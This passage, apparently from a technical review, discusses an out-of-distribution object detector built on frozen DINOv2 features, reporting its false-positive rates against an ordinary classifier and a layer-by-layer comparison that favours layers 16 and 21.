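If the detector has little evidence either way, the score stays near 1. This matters because real unknown objects differ from pasted ones, and an ordinary classifier tends to give confident answers far from its training data. Averaged over five benchmarks, the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of known pixels when its threshold was set to catch 95% of unknown ones, compared with 4.4% for an ordinary classifier on the same features.

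Hölle and colleagues trained detectors on layers 1, 6, 12, 16, 21 and 24 and tested them on one validation set of unusual objects. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, the final layer was weaker, and layers 1, 6 and 12 did poorly. They suggest that the early layers hold too little information about what an object is. They use layer 21 in the rest of their experiments.

This agrees with the broader pattern for frozen transformers, in which the best layer for unfamiliar data is often not the last but is still fairly high up. It is weak evidence about segmentation accuracy, though, because a layer that makes unfamiliar things stand out, as in *Mysteries of the Deep*, isn't necessarily good for classifying them. The detector also takes its input from a single layer, so the test can't show whether edges from layer 6 would sharpen the outline of an object already detected from layer 21. Since DINOv2 stays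 frozen, a detector on layer 21 and a segmentation decoder that uses several layers could run on the same network.
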